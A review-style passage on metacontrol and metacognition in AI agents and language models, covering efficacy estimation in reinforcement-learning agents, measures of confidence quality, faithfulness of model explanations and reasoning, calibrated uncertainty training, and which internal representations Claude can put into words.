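Their review describes a task called "observe or bet" that requires this judgement. On each turn, the agent either observes an option's reward without earning anything, or bets on an option without seeing the reward. On some bets, the task replaces the agent's choice with a random one.

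Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, there are ten turns left, and one observation reveals which lever gives the reward. If the task replaces the agent's choice of lever with a random one with probability $p$, betting on the right lever earns $1-p/2$ on average, since half the random choices also land on it. On average, an agent that observes once and then bets nine times earns $9(1-p/2)$, while one that bets all ten times without observing earns 5.

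| Share of choices replaced | Observe once, then bet | Bet blindly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 6.75 | 5.00 |
| 100% | 4.50 | 5.00 |

Observing is worthwhile only if the task replaces fewer than 89% of choices. To estimate that share, the agent has to track action prediction errors, which are mismatches between the action it chose and the one that took place.

In *Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield (2026) trained people and deep reinforcement learning agents on a task in which the degree of control changed. They use "metacontrol" to mean estimating the value of exerting control. Only agents designed to explicitly predict their own action prediction errors solved the task, and these agents behaved much like the human participants.

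The design in the 2024 review suggests why the explicit prediction matters. One extra unit learns to predict the agent's efficacy, meaning how reliably its choices take effect, and passes the estimate to the part of the network that selects actions. Without this unit, the agent has to learn to track mismatches from reward alone. But tracking them brings no reward until the agent uses the result to decide when to observe, which it can't do until it has learned to track them. Training the extra unit gives the network direct feedback on the agent's efficacy.

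The networks' activations fit this explanation. Efficacy accounted for much of the variation in memory in networks with the extra unit, but not in networks trained only on reward. The finding applies to the networks and training methods in these experiments, and a different network might learn to track its efficacy from reward alone.

The agents with the extra unit also handled a second task, in which they could "sleep" for a turn to increase their efficacy. The right response in this task is the opposite of that in the first, because an agent that already has plenty of control has less reason to seek more.

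People may estimate control differently, by comparing two predictions of what will happen next. An "actor" model takes the person's own action into account, and a "spectator" model doesn't. If the actor model predicts better, the person's actions have an effect. In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues found that people's choices and brain activity fit this comparison.

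Sandbrink and colleagues also trained agents to overestimate or underestimate their control. In the lever example, if the task replaced 50% of an agent's choices but the agent estimated 95%, it would bet blindly and earn 5 instead of 6.75. An agent with no control that assumed it had full control would waste a turn observing and earn 4.5 instead of 5.

The resulting behaviour partly matched that of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits in questionnaires. An earlier preprint, *Understanding human meta-control and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, claimed a match in its abstract without this qualification. Even a close match wouldn't show that these people misjudge their control, since someone who observes too little might instead care less about the reward.

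### Separating self-judgement from skill

To compare how well people or agents judge their own decisions, researchers need a score that doesn't depend on how good they are at the task. In perception experiments, they often use the M-ratio, which compares how well a person distinguishes two stimuli with how well an imaginary observer would have to distinguish them to produce the person's confidence ratings. But the M-ratio can be too high if the difficulty varies, as it does in most learning tasks, where only the first choices are guesses.

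Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, developed the MetaRL.Ratio for such tasks. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Fit a simple Q-learning model to a person's choices. This is the Forward model.
2. Fit a second copy to the person's confidence ratings. This is the Backward model.
3. Let both models play the task, and measure how often each chooses the better option.
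4. Divide the Backward model's result by the Forward model's.

The ratio is 1 if the confidence ratings are as good a guide to the better option as the choices are. To turn a model's choice into a confidence rating, the researchers use

$$\text{confidence}=L+(H-L)\,P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability that the model gives to the chosen option. With $L=2$ and $H=5$, a choice with a probability of 0.9 gets a rating of 4.7, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 2.3. Fitting $L$ and $H$ to each person allows for the fact that some people give higher ratings than others.

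The researchers tested the measure on 54 students who chose between two slot machines and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One machine gave an average reward of 60 and the other 40, and these averages swapped every 18 to 22 turns. In the harder condition, the rewards varied more.

| Share of better choices | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Forward model | 0.76 | 0.68 |
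| Backward model | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Average MetaRL.Ratio | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The students did worse in the harder condition, but their ratio didn't change significantly. In the easier condition, the ratio was almost unrelated to how well each student chose, with a correlation of −0.07.

The correction for general over- or underconfidence is less complete. The ratio's correlation with a student's average confidence was 0.85 without $L$ and $H$, and still 0.40 with them. It fell to 0.19 when the researchers also accounted for each rating's dependence on the previous one. However, it was 0.41 after the same adjustment when they used a more complex model that matched the students' choices better.

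The ratio also doesn't fall to zero when a student's ratings contain no information. The Backward model would then presumably choose at random and be right half the time, giving a ratio of about $0.5/0.76=0.66$ in the easier condition and $0.5/0.68=0.74$ in the harder one, so poor self-judgement would score higher in a harder task. Subtracting 0.5 from both models' results before dividing would give about 0.81 and 0.78 for these students.

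Ershadmanesh and colleagues suggest that automated decision-makers need such a measure too, because their performance also varies, but they tested the measure only on people and simulated learners.

### Knowledge of the policy, or another prediction about the task?

Even a highly sensitive confidence output might contain no knowledge of the agent's own policy. Suppose an agent in the key-and-door task usually chooses correctly near the key and often chooses wrongly far from it. A separate network with no access to anything inside the agent could learn to predict these errors from the distance to the key alone.

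In *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, Ryota Kanai and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, that a meta-representation should represent the computation that turns inputs into outputs, not just the states it produces. A system with such representations could compare one network with another. A single confidence number falls well short of this standard, although it could still depend on information from inside the policy.

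One way to test whether an agent's confidence uses private information is to train an outside observer on the same states, actions and outcomes, but without the agent's activations. If the observer predicts the agent's errors as well as the agent's confidence does, there is no evidence that the confidence uses private information. In the perceptual version of MAPS, the second network receives only the difference between the first network's input and output, which an outside observer could also calculate.

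A stronger test would change the policy but keep the task the same. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time near the key and 60% of the time far from it, visits both areas equally often, and reports confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. Researchers could then retrain the policy to swap the two accuracies while keeping the confidence network fixed.

| Policy | Right near the key | Right far from the key | Sensitivity if confidence depends only on distance | Sensitivity if confidence follows the policy |
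|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Retrained | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Reversing the agent's strengths is a better test than damaging the policy. A confidence network that responded to any unfamiliar activation would output lower confidence after damage, even if it couldn't distinguish which decisions had become worse. To pass the reversal test, it would have to output higher confidence far from the key. A failure would be harder to interpret, because retraining might have moved the relevant information into activations that the fixed network can't decode.

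Researchers who study animal memory face a similar problem. In an experiment by Robert Hampton, monkeys could decline a memory test and take a smaller reward instead. They declined more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture to remember. Since the options on the screen were the same either way, the monkeys seemed to be responding to the state of their memory.

*Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes an artificial neural network that evolved similar behaviour in a simulation. The researchers ruled out a simple reflex to particular stimuli and traced the behaviour to two neurons that regulate connections elsewhere in the network. These findings are better evidence of self-monitoring than a confidence score alone, but they concern the network's memory rather than its policy.

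The efficacy estimate in the metacontrol agents measures how often an agent's choices take effect in the task, whatever those choices are, so it isn't knowledge of the policy either. It still improves the agents' decisions, because they use it to judge when information is worth getting.

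## Explanations and self-assessments in natural language

A confidence score can help a person decide how much to rely on an agent's decision, but it doesn't explain why the agent made it. Statements in natural language can do both. A language model may describe another agent, an agent may write out its reasoning before it acts, or a model may state how sure it is, and each kind of statement can be wrong in a different way.

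### A language model describes another agent

The method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* explains an agent through a decision tree distilled from its behaviour. It needs only the agent's states and actions, so in principle it can explain any policy. To explain one action, the researchers record the tree's path to that action, with the result of each test, and a template turns the path into text. A language model then writes the explanation from this text, the action, a description of the task and some worked examples.

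Suppose a path for the key-and-door task reads "has the key: no; key to the left: yes; move left". The language model might write, "The agent moves left to fetch the key, because it needs the key to open the door." The path supports the first half of that sentence. The second half is true of the task, but it comes from what the language model has learned about keys and doors, and nothing in the path shows that the door affects the network's choice.

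Errors can also arise earlier, because the tree may not match the agent. Even an accurate path covers only the tests that led to the current action, so it may give little information about what the agent will do next.

The researchers ran their most detailed tests on a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Agents with the "rescue" strategy deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while agents with the "search" strategy explore every room first. People wrote the strategies by hand, so the researchers knew the correct explanation for every action. But a tree can probably copy a handwritten strategy more easily than it can copy a neural network's, so the tests are more informative about the path and the wording than about the tree.

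Some states are ambiguous because both strategies take the same action there and differ only on the next step. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the right strategy in such states. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Rescue agents | Search agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
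| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to make the plausible assumption that an agent in a rescue task would put rescue first, which was wrong for every search agent. The path corrected GPT-4's account of the strategy but helped less with details, and GPT-4 identified the search agents' specific goal in only 35% of these states.

Paths also led to far less invented content than the other inputs. Giving GPT-4 examples of states and actions sometimes led to more invented content than giving it no information, apparently because GPT-4's answers were more cautious when it had nothing to interpret.

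In one study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with path-based explanations as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with example-based explanations, and 18 times as high as with the path written out by a template. This suggests that the last two kinds of explanation made people's predictions worse. Path-based explanations did not differ significantly from those written by a human expert.

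People did badly with the template even though it contained the whole path, so much of the benefit seems to come from the language model's interpretation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to avoid invented content, because the model can add false statements when it interprets.

People's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They liked example-based explanations about as much as path-based ones. Some participants admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still preferred it or rated it equally.

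The researchers also conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. Participants' odds of reporting a problem could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter as high to ten times as high when there was one as when there wasn't.

The paper argues that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. This is reasonable for someone who wants to predict where a robot will go next, but an auditor also needs to know about the mistakes the tree leaves out.

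### Reasoning that a driving model writes before it acts

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, often with an instruction, and outputs movements. Some of these models first write a few sentences of reasoning, which become part of the input for choosing the action. The reasoning can therefore influence the action, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose it. On 200 scenes, they compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better trajectories even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse.

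Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "keep lane", and then outputs a trajectory. They define two standards for this text:

- **Mechanistic faithfulness** requires the written steps to cause the trajectory, which makes it a form of causal faithfulness. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the planned trajectory should turn right.
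- **Behavioural faithfulness** requires the scene, the written steps and the trajectory to be consistent with one another. A judge can check this without changing anything.

With a perfect judge, a mechanistically faithful model would pass every consistency check, but so would a model that chose its trajectory first and then wrote an explanation to match.

The formal definition of mechanistic faithfulness seems too strict for any competent driver to satisfy. It allows the scene to affect the trajectory only through the written manoeuvre, but "keep lane" requires different steering on different bends. A more practical definition would let the text determine the manoeuvre and the image determine the exact path.

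Foutter and colleagues train their planner for behavioural faithfulness with a critic called Pinocchio, a smaller model that judges whether two items are consistent. It checks five pairs, including the manoeuvre with the trajectory and the justification with the trajectory. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\text{ADE}(a,a^*)+\sum_{(u,v)}\lambda_{u,v}\log c(u,v)\Big]$$

$\text{ADE}(a,a^*)$ is the average distance between the planned trajectory $a$ and an expert driver's trajectory $a^*$. $c(u,v)$ is the critic's estimated probability that items $u$ and $v$ are consistent, and $\lambda_{u,v}$ is the weight of each pair. The logarithm penalizes clear contradictions heavily. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.1 for a pair with a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a pair with a probability of 0.1.

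The researchers trained the planner on driving scenes from the United States and evaluated it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The last three columns show how often the items were consistent.

| Training | Trajectory error | Manoeuvre and trajectory | Justification and trajectory | All five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for the trajectory | 4.17 | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
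| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward for the trajectory and consistency | 4.32 | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Even after training for consistency, the trajectory didn't fit the stated manoeuvre in 17.5% of scenes and the justification in 28.9%. Some of the improvement over the other methods may be an artefact, because Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair.

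The researchers then used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner's trajectory responded appropriately in 21 scenes and its reasoning in 12, but the reasoning correctly accounted for the trajectory's response in only five. The paper describes this as 1.6 times the rate of the best existing model, which did so in three. More importantly, the reasoning didn't properly account for the trajectory's response in the other 16 of the 21 scenes. These images were unlike anything in the planner's training, so ordinary driving may produce fewer mismatches.

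All these figures measure behavioural faithfulness, so they don't show whether the written reasoning caused the trajectories.

### Training a model to state how sure it is

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. If nine of ten answers agree, researchers can treat 0.9 as the model's intrinsic confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to state this number, an ability they call faithful calibration. It differs from ordinary calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer and says it is certain is faithfully calibrated but badly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

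During training, the model writes several answers to each question and gives every sentence a confidence score. The reward depends on how closely these scores match the intrinsic confidence, and on accuracy, ordinary calibration and format. Training reinforces the answers that receive a higher reward than the average for that question.

The new element, metacognitive feedback, is a second judgement. The model estimates what share of the confidence scores in its answer are faithful. If the true share is $F$ and the estimate is $\hat F$, the quality of the judgement is

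$$Z=1-(\hat F-F)^2$$

Let $f$ be the part of an answer's reward that comes from faithfulness, and $\bar f$ its average over all the answers to the question. Training multiplies the difference $f-\bar f$ by $1+Z$ for answers with above-average faithfulness and leaves it unchanged for the others.

Suppose three of an answer's four scores are faithful, so $F=0.75$, and the answer's faithfulness reward is 0.20 above average. If the model estimates $F$ as 0.65, then $Z=0.99$ and the 0.20 becomes 0.40. If it estimates $F$ as 0, then $Z=0.44$ and the 0.20 becomes 0.29. Poor self-judgement therefore still increases the reinforcement, but by less than good self-judgement does.

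This complicates the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of the benefit could come from giving faithfulness more weight, regardless of how accurate the model's self-assessments are. Using a constant multiplier, or shuffling the values of $Z$ among the answers, would separate these effects.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 trivia questions from the PopQA dataset and tested them on ten datasets, including PopQA. The table gives averages for two models with eight billion parameters each. A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect.

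| Method | Llama: faithfulness | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: faithfulness | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Special prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning is for Qwen, while the gain for Llama is 9%. Even for Qwen, the feedback raised faithfulness on PopQA only from 0.75 to 0.85. The difference was much larger on some unfamiliar datasets, such as HaluEval, which tests whether models can detect invented content. Qwen scored 0.20 on it with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.82 with the feedback. The feedback therefore helped Qwen mainly by making what it learned carry over to new tasks.

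The choice of training questions also mattered. The researchers asked each model to rate, on many questions, how well its wording matched its confidence, then trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they instead used random questions for Qwen, its faithfulness fell from 0.83 to 0.76 and its accuracy from 0.57 to 0.23.

Better faithfulness doesn't make a model more reliable overall. With a special prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.70 for faithfulness but 0.78 for accuracy. The small models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully but gave wrong answers much more often.

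Liu and colleagues also had another language model turn the scores into phrases that express doubt or certainty. This hardly affected faithfulness, which was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen after the rewriting.

An outsider could get the same information by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, but the trained model provides an estimate without the repetition.

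### Rules that guide an agent during play

An agent needs more than a confidence score to decide what to change. In *Adapting Like Humans*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) use written rules to guide these changes. One model plays Atari games, while a second, GPT-4o mini, reviews the recent play and adds or deletes rules in a memory that holds up to 20. The rules become part of the first model's prompt. They grow more specific over time, from general reminders, such as to identify different types of enemies, to advice such as when to move to avoid a particular enemy.

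GPT-4o mini reviews the play every three steps at first. The interval grows after each review and reaches its maximum of 15 steps after about ten reviews.

Every 100 steps, the player also retrains on recent situations. It proposes eight actions for each situation, and training reinforces the most common one. If five of the eight proposals are "fire", the player becomes more likely to fire, even if firing earns no points. The rules might prevent this, because GPT-4o mini receives the game's rewards when it writes them.

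The player was fine-tuned on 33 games, then tested on 12 others with and without each component. The table counts the games where the published score improved or got worse. It leaves out Skiing, where the paper seems to have counted the most negative score as the best.

| Change | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add rules to the fine-tuned player | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Add retraining to the fine-tuned player | 3 | 1 | 7 |
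| Add rules to a player that retrains | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Add retraining to a player with rules | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Retraining did more harm than good without the rules, but with them it helped in almost every game. This fits the idea that the rules improve the proposals before retraining reinforces the most common one.

The paper reports that rules alone and retraining alone gave similar results. In its table, retraining alone has the best score in three games and rules alone in none, but two of those three are ties and the third is Skiing. The comparison in the text is therefore weak evidence on whether either method is better.

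The published scores have no margins of error and seem to vary a lot. In Carnival, changing only the review schedule produced scores from 300 to 2,660, while removing the rules reduced the score from 2,660 to 500.

These ablations remove the whole memory, so they don't show whether the player follows any particular rule. Researchers could delete one rule and see whether the matching behaviour disappears, or give the player rules from a different game. The second test would also show whether any sensible-looking advice in the prompt would have helped.

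The agent combines explicit knowledge with self-regulation, since a readable record of its experience changes how it plays and what it reinforces. But most of the rules describe the game rather than the agent's own weaknesses.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, give an agent a memory of how its reasoning succeeded or failed. The agent uses a language model to search for information over many steps. At each step, a quick check compares the model's uncertainty with the amount of disagreement among the documents found. Uncertainty is suspicious only when the documents agree. If the agent is much more or much less certain than in similar successful searches, the system consults the memory and suggests a correction. Sun and colleagues report consistent improvements on several search benchmarks.

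### Which internal contents can reach words

A model can describe its own processing accurately only if the relevant information can influence its words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated this in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later in the text. They calculated these patterns from

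$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ contains the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ contains those of the final layer at the same or a later position. $J_\ell$ measures how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ affects $h_{\text{final},t'}$. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts to find patterns that generally lead towards a word, whatever the text is about.

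In one experiment, researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before Claude answered "soccer". When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".

That result is not very surprising, since the method selects patterns for their effect on words. A better test uses activations that represent a whole concept and were found by another method. Gurnee and colleagues split these into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations. Swapping in another concept's word patterns put that concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the remainder was swapped. Most of what Claude represents about a concept therefore has little direct influence on whether it can name that concept.

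Some of the information that a model doesn't put into words still affects what it does. In one test, Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking their length. When the researchers asked for the length directly, Claude answered 46. They then replaced the internal patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties. Claude's answer changed to 65, but it still broke the line in the same place when it continued the passage.

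Claude's answer and its line breaks therefore depended on different representations of the same quantity. If Claude said that it broke a line because it had reached 46 characters, the number could be right even though the statement and the line break came from different processes. Checking the statement against the text would not reveal this.

Word patterns matter more for multi-step reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the animal first. Replacing the word pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that removing the most active word patterns left Claude's fluency and recall of simple facts largely intact but reduced multi-step reasoning almost to zero.

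If other models work this way, their explanations are more likely to be faithful for decisions that take several steps of reasoning than for well-practised skills. A driving model might describe why it chose a detour more accurately than how it steers round a bend, but nobody has shown this for driving models. Even for Claude, the method mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary item, so Claude may also be able to report some of what the method doesn't find in longer phrases. The method also doesn't work on networks that can't produce words, such as the one in the key-and-door task.
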